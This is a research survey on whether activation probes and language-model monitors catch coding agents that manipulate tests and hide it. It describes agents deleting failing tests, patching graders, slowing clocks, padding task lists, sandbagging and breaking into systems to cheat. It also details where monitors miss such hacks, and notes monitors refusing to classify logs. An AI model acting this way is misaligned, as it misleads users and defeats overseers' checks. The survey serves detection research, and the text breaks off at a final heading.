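# Do deception probes and monitors detect concealed test manipulation by coding agents?

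## Test manipulation, misleading reports and the tools that look for them

A coding agent is a language model that works on software with little supervision. It reads and edits files, runs commands and responds to their output, and when it stops it tells the user what it has done. The usual check on its work is a set of automated tests, which are short programs that run the code and compare the result with the right answer. Software teams use tests to decide which changes to accept, and benchmark designers use them to score agents. AI companies use them in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the attempts that score well shape its later behaviour. The agent can often edit the tests as well as the code, so it can pass by fixing the code or by weakening the tests.

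A reward hack is an action that earns a task's score without doing what the task's designer intended. Test manipulation is a reward hack that involves deleting, editing, bypassing or special-casing tests. Special-casing means writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise counts a solution as cheating when it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "cheating" without necessarily implying an intent to deceive.

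Two kinds of tool look for this behaviour. Probes are small classifiers that take the model's internal activations as input while it runs. Monitors are separate language models that review what the agent wrote and did. Some of these tools are designed to detect cheating and others to detect lying, which are different because an agent can delete a test before it has lied to anyone.

### One run, two events

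In an invented example, a user asks an agent to fix a calendar program that miscounts the days in leap years. The project has 42 tests, and only `test_leap_day` fails. The agent rewrites the date function three times, but the test fails each time. It then notes in its reasoning, which the user does not normally read, that removing the test would give a clean run. It deletes the test and runs the suite again, and the remaining 41 tests pass. Its closing message, called the final report, tells the user that it has fixed the leap-year bug and that all tests pass. The ordered record of the run's messages, reasoning, commands and results is called the trajectory, or transcript.

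The hack is the deletion, which the agent carried out with a command. It would count as a hack even if the agent had written no final report. The report is misleading because it leaves out the deletion, even though "all tests pass" is literally true of the 41 tests that remain. This omission makes the hack a concealed one. If the agent had admitted the deletion, it would be a disclosed hack.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study from the research organisation Transluce, describes a similar case from a real run. A user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests. The agent removed a failing test from `resume_test.go`, noted the removal in its reasoning, and then told the user, with a green tick, that the integration tests were converted.

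The rubrics that Transluce published with the study assess misleading reports and test manipulation separately. A report is misleading if a user who read only the agent's prose would believe something false that the agent's own logs showed correctly, even if the agent did not lie deliberately. For changes to tests, the rubrics distinguish repair from gaming. Adding a missing field to a faulty test's sample data is repair, because the test can still catch the errors it was written to catch, while deleting the assertion that failed is gaming. Gaming still counts if the agent discloses it, unless an informed user explicitly allowed it.

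A hack also doesn't have to work. Suppose a second test had still failed after the agent deleted `test_leap_day`. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of hack detection in code generation, argues that the attempt should still count. It gives each trajectory two labels. The first records whether the final files contain a shortcut. The second also requires that the shortcut fooled the visible tests while the code fails a hidden set. A detector trained only on the second label learns to classify failed hacks as innocent.

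A run can contain a hack, a misleading report, both or neither. Below, the two examples without a hack come from the worked cases in Transluce's rubrics.

| | Accurate final report | Misleading final report |
|---|---|---|
| Hack | The agent deletes `test_leap_day` and tells the user that it did so because the bug remains. | The agent deletes `test_leap_day` and reports the bug fixed and all tests passing. |
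| No hack | The agent restores missing entries in a configuration file, runs the suite, and reports 256 tests passed and 8 left out, as the output shows. | The agent deploys a new menu link and lists it as verified, although the page sat behind a login and the agent never saw it. |

In a dataset of only concealed hacks and honest successes, every run with a hack also has a misleading report, so the dataset cannot show which of the two a detector responds to. Disclosed hacks and misleading reports about clean work can separate them, because each has one without the other.

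### How a probe scores the run

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, the activation, written h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

Here w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and s is the score for that token. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far the activation lies along it.

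Logistic regression learns the weights from examples that people or other models have labelled y = 1 (positive) or y = 0 (negative). It turns each score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and finds the w and b that minimize the total of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], usually with a penalty on large weights. Confident mistakes add the most to this total. Training the probe does not change the language model. A deception probe and a hack probe differ only in their training examples, which are honest and deceptive text for the first and clean and hacked work for the second. On the leap-year run, a deception probe's score should peak in the final report and a hack probe's around the deletion, but this has to be tested.

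A run has thousands of tokens and needs one score, so the token scores have to be pooled, and the pooling method can change the result. Suppose the agent generates 600 tokens in the turn where it deletes the test. The 12 tokens of the deletion command score +4 and the other 588 score −1. The run looks innocent if judged by the mean, which is −0.9, but guilty if judged by the maximum, which is +4. However, using the maximum can also flag an honest run because of a single stray token. Jiang and colleagues use a compromise as their main live detector. They join the activations from two layers, score every token, and average the eight highest scores. They also train probes on the average activation and on the activation at the last token alone.

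The operator must also decide which tokens to score. Jiang and colleagues score the agent's last turn of code-writing. A probe applied only to the closing message of the leap-year run would not score the deletion command. The closing message's activations might still carry some trace of that command, because a language model computes each activation from all the preceding text.

### What a monitor reads and returns

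A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that receives the agent's written reasoning, usually together with its actions. In the leap-year run, its input would include the passage where the agent proposes removing the test, followed by the removal. An action monitor receives tool calls, tool results and files, but not the reasoning. Its input would include the deletion and the drop in the test count from 42 to 41, but not the agent's reason for deleting the test. If it also doesn't receive the final report, it can detect the hack but not whether the agent disclosed it.

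Monitors cannot always read a model's reasoning, because some transcripts do not include it. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, built the MALT dataset to check its own monitors, and only 4,426 of the 10,919 transcripts in it include reasoning.

Monitors return either a graded suspicion score or a verdict. Transluce's judge, Claude Opus 5 working from a rubric, returns a verdict. For what Transluce calls overselling, meaning misleading claims of success, the judge collects the agent's claims, looks for evidence for each in the tool output and the reasoning, and disregards any gap the agent pointed out. For what Transluce calls monitor evasion, it identifies the check on the agent's work, looks for an act that weakened that check, and checks whether the user authorised the act. In both cases it writes out its analysis, then answers yes or no on whether the behaviour is present,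 whether the call was close, and whether the case is severe. While refining the rubrics, the team also had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a defence of the agent in every case the judge had flagged as severe.

These two rubrics closely match the two axes of the table. The leap-year run should be flagged on both, and the version in which the agent admits the deletion should be flagged only on monitor evasion. A monitor that returns a single "suspicion" score doesn't make this distinction.

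### Measuring a detector

Researchers mostly compare detectors by two measures. The first, AUROC (or AUC), is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. The second is the true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of positive cases a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag a given share of negative ones.

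Suppose a monitor scores ten runs. The five that contain hacks score 0.95, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the five clean runs score 0.70, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10. Each of the top three hacks scores higher than all five clean runs, the hack at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the hack at 0.30 scores higher than three. The hack therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of a hack and a clean run, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. If the operator allows one false alarm among the five clean runs, an FPR of 20%, a threshold of 0.5 catches four of the five hacks, a TPR of 80%. If the operator allows none, the threshold has to rise above 0.70 and the TPR falls to 60%.

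AUROC averages a detector's performance over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use, so it can make the detector look better than it would be in practice. In MALT, the best monitors reach an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking. METR found that the best monitors catch 80% to 90% of the true cases at a 5% false positive rate, and it sees much room for improvement where very few false alarms are acceptable.

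Agents cheat more on some programming problems than on others, so a detector could score well just by recognising the problem. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues compare hacked and clean attempts at the same problem, compute an AUC for each problem, and average the AUCs.

### Natural, elicited and staged cases

A detector's measured performance depends on where its positive cases came from. These cases can be natural, where the agent hacks unprompted; elicited, where a prompt invites the hack; or staged, where an instruction tells the model to lie or play a deceiver.

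Natural cases are scarce and slow to confirm, so most datasets rely on the other kinds. Of the 1,676 MALT transcripts with confirmed behaviour of interest, 1,505 come from prompted runs. In most of these, METR staged the behaviour by telling the model to underperform or sabotage the task and to keep this out of its code and output. The model often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, so METR used another model to edit the mentions out. MALT has only 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking. METR found them through odd scores, some automated classification and searches for words such as "cheating" and "hack", a method that probably favours hacks that leave readable evidence. METR warns that its prompted examples are often obvious and may lack realism.

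The dataset behind *HACKTRACE* is much larger, with 173,561 trajectories from the small open model Qwen3-8B, and its hacks were deliberately elicited. One prompt makes printing "ALL PASS" the agent's only goal and lets it edit the test file. Under a neutral prompt, in a setting where the agent could not edit the tests, shortcuts appeared in 0.9% of 4,000 trajectories. Jiang and colleagues say they study how to detect a policy that takes shortcuts, not how often models take them unasked.

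Cheating counts as "natural" if the agent was not prompted to cheat, even if it happens in a honeypot, a test environment with a tempting loophole left open on purpose. Zhang's 8,600 sessions of real coding work are closer to ordinary use than a honeypot is.

### How often current models cheat

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched at the start of December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on the results, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

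These rates cover cheating in general, so the share of runs with test manipulation must be the same or lower. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan counts both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent told to free disk space deleted a file that another team was still using.

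The rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie on Gray Swan's scenarios, but on a honeypot benchmark described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 cheats in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a set of METR tasks on which the older Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. The survey finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

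At least one model also cheated less when told about the test. In a single honeypot environment, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the benchmark measured agent behaviour. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative. It also describes how a concealed hack can fool a human checker. At first, peralice mistook some of the grader's cheating flags for bugs because Fable 5.2's account of its solutions sounded honest, but then found that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model had described.

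The closest figure for test manipulation in ordinary use comes from Zhang, who found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. That category includes deleting failing tests, but also skipped reviews and unauthorised merges. Severe overselling was about as common. The rate of severe monitor evasion was 0.0% in 3,671 sessions from Transluce's own staff, so the 1.9% may depend heavily on who was using the agents and for what.

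Low rates make detection harder. If a monitor performed as well on SWE-chat as METR's best monitors do on MALT, it would catch 85% of cases at a 5% false positive rate. In 10,000 sessions with 190 real cases, it would catch about 160 and raise about 490 false alarms, so about three in four flags would be false.

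## The case for monitors that read the transcript

A coding agent acts only through tool calls, and the transcript records each call and its result. Test results depend on things those calls can change: the test files, the program's output, the test runner's settings and sometimes the computer's clock. To pass without a working program, an agent has to alter one of these or write code that special-cases the tests. Either way, the transcript contains the change as text, so a capable reader should be able to find it without access to the model's internals.

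This argument holds whatever the agent's motives and however it words its final report. In the leap-year run, the deletion is in the transcript whatever the agent told the user afterwards. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to see because an agent can do it simply by giving the weak answer that a less able model would have given honestly. In METR's tests, hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors made them worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference to detecting reward hacks, although few of the hacked runs had visible reasoning to hide.

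Monitors also have practical advantages over probes. They work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot read, and they can identify the suspicious line of code for a person to check, whereas a probe gives only a score.

### METR's monitors

METR drew MALT's transcripts from the software and research tasks it uses to measure agents' abilities. They cover 403 tasks and 21 models. The monitors were OpenAI and Anthropic models, all given the same prompt. METR split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor always had the task description. The monitor then gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 and a reason.

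GPT-5 did best as a monitor. At a 5% false positive rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the hacks. METR picked 5% because its staff could review roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini did worse, with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.89, compared with 0.96 for the best monitor. Claude models did rather poorly, and METR suspects this is because it used the same untuned prompt for every model.

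These are good results for an untuned prompt, but they are based on MALT's 103 unprompted hacks. The monitor caught about 90 of them (87%), and sampling error alone means the true rate could be between about 80% and 92%. The comparison was also easier than real monitoring, because METR's main results compared the hacks with entirely benign runs and left out runs with other labels, such as those in which the agent gave up early.

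MALT also includes hacks that are not test manipulation. One agent, asked to make a fine-tuning script run faster, skipped the training and linked to the original model instead. This leaves text in a script, as deleting a test does, so the argument for monitors applies to it too. However, METR gives no separate catch rate for manipulated tests.

Monitors can miss evidence that is plainly visible in the transcript. In another run, an agent asked to speed up some GPU code replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran at a thousandth of normal speed, so that the scorer would measure a very short running time. It explained the trick in a comment, but o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not mocked any timers. METR thinks better prompts, fine-tuning and more capable monitors would prevent many such misses.

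METR also found that monitors rarely gave intermediate scores on the 0 to 10 scale, although GPT-5 did so more often. Operators can normally reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but that doesn't work if the false alarms already score 10.

### Stronger monitors and subtler hacks

A year later, *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reran the test with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacks. Every monitor caught one case in which OpenAI's o3 was supposed to build a system that solves programming problems in Rust. The model noticed that its code shared a package with the grader and patched the scoring function so that every submission would pass.

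According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, GPT-5 caught 98% of the hacks, compared with 87% for the best monitors in METR's own test. The two tests may have used different runs, since METR publicly released only 7,179 of MALT's transcripts, and there were so few hacks that the eleven-point gap amounts to only about eleven runs. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect that the models would have complied with a different prompt, but they wanted to stay close to METR's.

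*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) sets monitors a harder problem. Its dataset, TRACE, contains 517 synthetic coding conversations, 268 with a hack and 249 without, averaging 26 messages each. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from a list of 54 kinds of hack. The researchers told it to let the hacks emerge gradually and to write clean runs that take some effort to recognise as clean. Three software engineers then reviewed the conversations.

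The monitors judged runs either one at a time or in groups of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best of them, scored 45% on single runs and 63% when it could compare runs. Deshpande and colleagues define the measure as a macro F1 score, though they sometimes describe the 63% as the share of hacks detected. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases found), and macro F1 averages the F1 for hacked runs with the F1 for clean runs. On TRACE's mix of runs, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a monitor that called every run clean would score about a third.

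So 45% is worse than guessing on this measure, and false alarms don't seem to be the main reason. Claude Opus 4.5 had perfect precision on single runs (every run it flagged contained a hack), but it found very few of the hacks. Monitors often treated it as proof of innocence when the user had accepted the agent's work or the agent had been open about a shortcut. They also tended to excuse degenerate code as ordinary bad engineering.

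Test manipulation was among the easier categories for models to identify. They scored between 0.6 and 0.95 at naming the type of hack when it targeted the test suite, compared with 0 to 0.4 when it depended on context, such as using leaked information. These scores cover only hacks that a model had already flagged, so they don't measure how many it missed. They are still consistent with the claim that test manipulation is comparatively easy to recognize from the code.

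Comparing runs within a group helped every model, especially when 90% of the runs were clean. The method suits reinforcement learning, where a model makes several attempts at the same task. Ordinary use provides a less natural comparison group because each user's session is a different job.

TRACE's low scores may be due as much to the setup as to the hacks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) gave six inexpensive models 5,021 examples from six datasets, including MALT and TRACE, and asked for the probability that each example contained a hack. Qwen 3.5 Flash, judging one run at a time, classified 80.2% of the MALT and TRACE runs correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on MALT, it got at least 64% of the TRACE runs right.

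The table gives results for the five models that Quan and colleagues tested on all six datasets. The false positive rates are for all the data at a 50% threshold.

| Monitor | AUROC on the other four datasets | AUROC on MALT and TRACE | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.978 | 0.878 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.978 | 0.902 | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.958 | 0.847 | 6.4% |
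| Llama 4 Scout | 0.913 | 0.791 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.805 | 0.871 | 35.3% |

For the first four models, the catch rate at the fixed threshold was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets. These are the two datasets with long runs and many tool calls, so the drop matters for monitoring coding agents. However, they also differ from the others in their tasks, their kinds of hack and how they were labelled, and any of these differences could contribute to the drop. The MALT figures aren't comparable with METR's 0.96, because Quan and colleagues also count sabotage as a hack.

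The closest match to test manipulation in *RH-Detect* is Countdown-Code, a dataset in which a model solving arithmetic puzzles can rewrite the script that checks its answers. The hacks were unprompted, and in each one the rewritten `test.py` no longer checked which numbers the model had used. The first four monitors in the table classified 98% to 100% of these runs correctly, while GPT-5 Nano classified 58% correctly. Even a cheap monitor is therefore usually enough when the transcript is short and the edit to the test file is blatant.

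### Telling a hack from an honest failure

The main objection to monitors is that they confuse hacking with honest failure. If a program passes its tests but doesn't work, the agent may have special-cased the tests, or it may have made a mistake that the tests didn't cover. A monitor that flags every such program as cheating will send its reviewers many false alarms, because honest failures are much more common than hacks.

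Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, built an environment in which agents sometimes hack the score and sometimes just fail. The task is clerical and involves no code. The agent must check four orders against their delivery records, and it sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score dishonestly by taking unfinished orders off the list, much as a coding agent might delete a failing test, or by marking an order complete without doing the work. To label a run, Kezendirane replays it, undoes the manipulation in the final state and recalculates the score. If the score drops, the manipulation had inflated it.

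Monitors could receive three views of each run. The first contained only the task and the agent's final report. The second added the full log of actions and results. The third also listed what each action had changed, such as which required orders it had removed from the list. The first view gives a monitor little evidence of manipulation, because an agent that removed its unfinished orders can truthfully report that everything on the list is complete, just as "all tests pass" was true of the 41 remaining tests.

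The first 60 runs used a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the agent. They included 14 attempted hacks, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane tried several monitors and prompts on these runs. One prompt defined manipulation as the two forbidden actions and nothing else. Another defined it as any action that raises the score without real progress.

| Monitor | Prompt | View | Hacks caught (of 14) | Honest failures flagged (of 35) |
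|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | Log | 10 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two named actions | Log and changes | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Effect on score | Log and changes | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | Log | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Two named actions | Log and changes | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | Log | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Effect on score | Log and changes | 9 | 1 |

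With Llama, prompts that missed fewer hacks raised more false alarms. Gemini caught more than half of the hacks in three of its four setups and never flagged more than 3 of the 35 honest failures. Adding the list of changes doubled Llama's false alarms and lowered Gemini's catch rate, even though the list nearly revealed the answer and should have made detection easier.

With only 14 hacks, none of these figures is precise. In the main comparison, between hacks and failures with inflated scores, Gemini's AUROC was 0.80 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). Its false alarm rate of one in 35, about 3%, is more believable because it is close to the 2.2% that Quan and colleagues measured for a preview version of the same model on very different data. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is itself a budget model, and Kezendirane ran it with minimal thinking, so the gap between Llama and Gemini is between two low-end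 monitors.

Llama's problem was mainly that it flagged a lot of ordinary work, whether the agent failed or succeeded. In a second set of 300 runs, with a different agent, it flagged 48% of honest failures and 35% of honest successes when given the list of changes and the prompt with the two named actions. Almost all of those failures had a visible score below the agent's real progress, so an inflated score can't have triggered the alarms.

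A third trick is a bigger problem for the argument that a capable reader will find the hack. An agent can pad its list with orders that nobody asked for and complete them to raise its share of completed orders. A coding agent could similarly add trivial tests to raise its pass rate. Kezendirane scripted 25 runs with the order-padding trick, which none of the prompts named. Gemini flagged none of them, even when the prompt defined manipulation by its effect. Its explanations usually mentioned the extra orders but failed to recognize that they inflated the score.

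Llama, given the log and the prompt naming the two actions, flagged all 25 padded runs and none of 25 honest ones. But its explanations all wrongly described the agent as removing required orders, when the agent had added unnecessary ones. This weakens a practical advantage of monitors, because a reviewer who checked the explanation would find no removed orders and might dismiss a correct alarm. All the padded runs came from a single script, and nobody has tested whether a stronger monitor, or the same one with a larger reasoning budget, would do better on them.

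### What the false alarms cost

How many alarms are real depends on how common hacks are. If a share π of runs contains a hack, then the share of alarms that are real, the monitor's precision, is

precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

If a monitor as good as METR's ran on the SWE-chat sessions that Zhang studied (π = 0.02, TPR 85%, FPR 5%), 26% of its alarms would be real. Catching every hack would raise that to only 29%. Lowering the false positive rate would help much more, and at a rate of 1.7%, half of the alarms would be real.

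The next table keeps the catch rate at 85% and varies the other two numbers. This makes the stricter settings look better than they would be in practice, because a monitor with a higher threshold would also catch fewer hacks.

| Share of runs with a hack | Precision at 5% FPR | Precision at 1% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 46% |
| 2% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 10% | 65% | 90% | 99% |
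| 30% | 88% | 97% | over 99% |

Some models cheat in 30% of runs or more on benchmarks with tempting loopholes, so the objection is much weaker there than in everyday use. In everyday use, it can be stronger than the 2% figure suggests, since Zhang found almost no severe cases in the sessions of Transluce's own staff.

In its summary, OpenTools highlights a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, meaning that two in five alarms are real. A false positive rate of 3% would produce that ratio if the prevalence were 2% and the catch rate 98%. Hall and Thompson conclude that today's monitors aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, because trying to do so produces too many false alarms, but that they are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

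### Whether more review can absorb them

A false alarm may not matter much if someone can dismiss it quickly. The monitor in the example would raise about 660 alarms in 10,000 sessions. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 110 hours, which is a lot for one team but far less than reading all 10,000 sessions would take. But the work grows in proportion to the number of sessions, and a company with millions of them could not pay people to do it.

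AI reviewers cost less than human reviewers, but they can still be expensive. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation. METR used other AI agents to help investigate, which cost roughly $400,000 in model usage, according to Hall and Thompson. The evidence was about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board that the agents had set up. Most coding sessions are far shorter, but length can also make monitors less accurate. Kezendirane cites a study by Martin and Roger in which frontier monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

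A second monitor could check the alarms raised by the first. If each caught 85% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of clean runs, and if their mistakes were independent, both would flag 72% of the hacks but only 0.25% of the clean runs. At 2% prevalence, about six in seven of the alarms confirmed by both would be real. The drop in false alarms would be well worth the lower catch rate, but this result depends entirely on the mistakes being independent.

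Evidence from TRACE suggests that monitors' false positives are not independent. Its three best monitors (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking) unanimously flagged 3.5% of the clean runs. This is a low false positive rate, as Deshpande and colleagues suggest, but it is much higher than independent errors would be likely to produce. Three independent monitors, each with a 5% false positive rate, would all flag the same clean run only about once in 8,000 clean runs. To reach 3.5% by chance, each would have to flag about a third of all clean runs. At 2% prevalence, requiring all three monitors to agree would raise precision only from 26% to 33%, even if they still unanimously flagged 85% of the hacks.

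In the same paper, different models gave the same verdict 90.9% of the time overall, and a single model agreed with itself on repeated runs 90.1% of the time. By that measure, asking a different model adds about as much new judgement as asking the same model again. TRACE's clean runs are deliberately hard to recognise as clean, so monitors might share fewer mistakes on ordinary sessions, but nobody should assume their mistakes are independent without measuring it.

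A second monitor can also wrongly dismiss real hacks. METR's investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of their analysis models, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Similarly, on TRACE, monitors excused hacks that the agent had been open about. A second monitor with this weakness would remove some false alarms, but also real hacks that come with a plausible justification.

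A simple program may be a better partner for a language-model monitor than a second language model, because justifications don't affect its verdict. Kezendirane wrote a check with two rules for the two known tricks. It caught all 14 hacks and flagged one honest failure, and combining it with Gemini gave the same result. The rules are the same conditions that define a hack in the labels, so the perfect catch rate is less impressive than it looks. The rules also missed every padded run.

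For coding agents, a comparable program could list every test that the agent deleted, skipped or edited. It would miss special-casing in the main code and would also flag legitimate repairs to faulty tests. A monitor would still have to tell repairs from hacks, but it would start from a short list of changes instead of a whole transcript. None of this works on actions missing from the log, and Kezendirane cites METR's October 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring as evidence that such gaps occur.

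Hall and Thompson recommend using monitors to estimate how common hacks are, which doesn't require reviewers to check every alarm. If the monitor flags a share q of all sessions, the estimated prevalence is (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). In the example, q is 6.6%, which gives the correct answer of 2%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the assumed false positive rate. Assuming 4% instead of 5% gives a prevalence of 3.2%, and assuming 6% gives 0.8%. An operator who takes the false positive rate from a benchmark could easily be off by a percentage point. Reading a random sample of the flagged sessions would remove most of the error by showing what share of the alarms is false.

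## The case for probes that read the model's activations

A monitor can only judge what an agent wrote and did, and agents don't always write down their reasons. Suppose one agent deletes `test_leap_day` because it wrongly concluded that the test is faulty, and another deletes it because it can't make the test pass. If neither explains why, a monitor has only two identical commands to judge. The agents' activations may still differ because they deleted the test for different reasons, and a probe might detect the difference. A probe might also distinguish hacks from honest failures, which monitors often confuse.

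Probes also add little computation, because the model already computes the activations they read. A linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications per token. Because it scores each token as the model generates it, an operator could in principle stop an agent partway through a turn.

All this assumes that a model's activations contain information about whether it is cheating. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) splits that assumption into parts researchers can test separately. It describes probes for a coding model's assessment of whether a solution is correct, its prediction of how the tests will score that solution, and any reasoning about an exploit. The researchers apply the probes to a fixed set of solutions that includes honest work, hacks and ordinary failures. If the probes indicated that a model had assessed its own solution as wrong but predicted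 that it would pass, that would be good evidence that the model had not simply made a mistake.

### Where deception probes came from

Early probes separated true statements from false ones. In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which looked for the intention to deceive instead. They trained logistic-regression probes on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, using two sets of examples.

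The first set consists of instruction pairs, which Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. One instruction in each pair tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers then insert the same statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply to both. They ignore the last five tokens so that the probe doesn't learn from whether the statement turns out to be true. Since the remaining words are the same in both replies, the probe has to learn how the instruction changes the activations.

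The second set consists of simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. The probe learns to predict which the model did.

The test scenarios were much closer to real deception than the one-line facts used to train the probe. They included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report AUROCs above 0.96 on such tests, which is impressive given that difference.

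*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 on a set of role-played lies and caught 87% of them at a 1% false positive rate. The same method reached an AUROC of only 0.791 on Qwen3 32B, even though the researchers tried every layer and ten versions of the instructions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate, but Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a mistake in how the released code set the threshold. The code used the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a reply by its average score. When they set the threshold from the averages, the catch rate fell to 73.2%. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

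### What the deception probes respond to

The original probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) shows how this can mislead an investigation. One team prepared a set of models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging. Deception probes gave consistently high scores to Cedar, a sandbagging model. They also fired on two harmless habits that the first team had trained into other models: overusing double negatives and repeating the options in multiple-choice questions. The second team could see what was setting off the probes but found no clean way to correct for it.

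The training examples may be part of the problem. In the instruction pairs, the instruction perfectly predicts the label, so a probe can do well by tracking whether a reply fits its instructions. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, using questions where the truth and the instructions conflict. For example, they asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, then compared the correct but badly formatted "(13)" with the wrong but well-formatted "[11]". The instruction-pair probe scored the correct answer as more truthful in only 17% of comparisons, and the role-play probe in 39%. Both did worse than guessing because they responded more to whether an answer followed instructions than to whether it was true. Coding agents are often told to make the tests pass, so a probe with this flaw could score a hack that follows the instruction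 as honest.

The choice of instructions also strongly affects a probe's performance. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller Google model, and found that the wording of the instructions explained about 71% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained less than 3%. On one test, where pressure leads a model to contradict facts it otherwise states correctly, the original wording gave an AUC of 0.374. Wording about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697, although the researchers picked that wording after seeing the results.

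Cooney and colleagues found that the instruction-pair probe did much worse on models that they had trained, not just prompted, to lie. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. Its AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest replies, but the threshold was no longer in the right place.

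The activations may contain the information despite these failures. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test set and scored them on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Probes work best on the kinds of cases they were trained on, so the obvious way to detect test manipulation is to train a probe on examples of it.

### A probe trained on hacks

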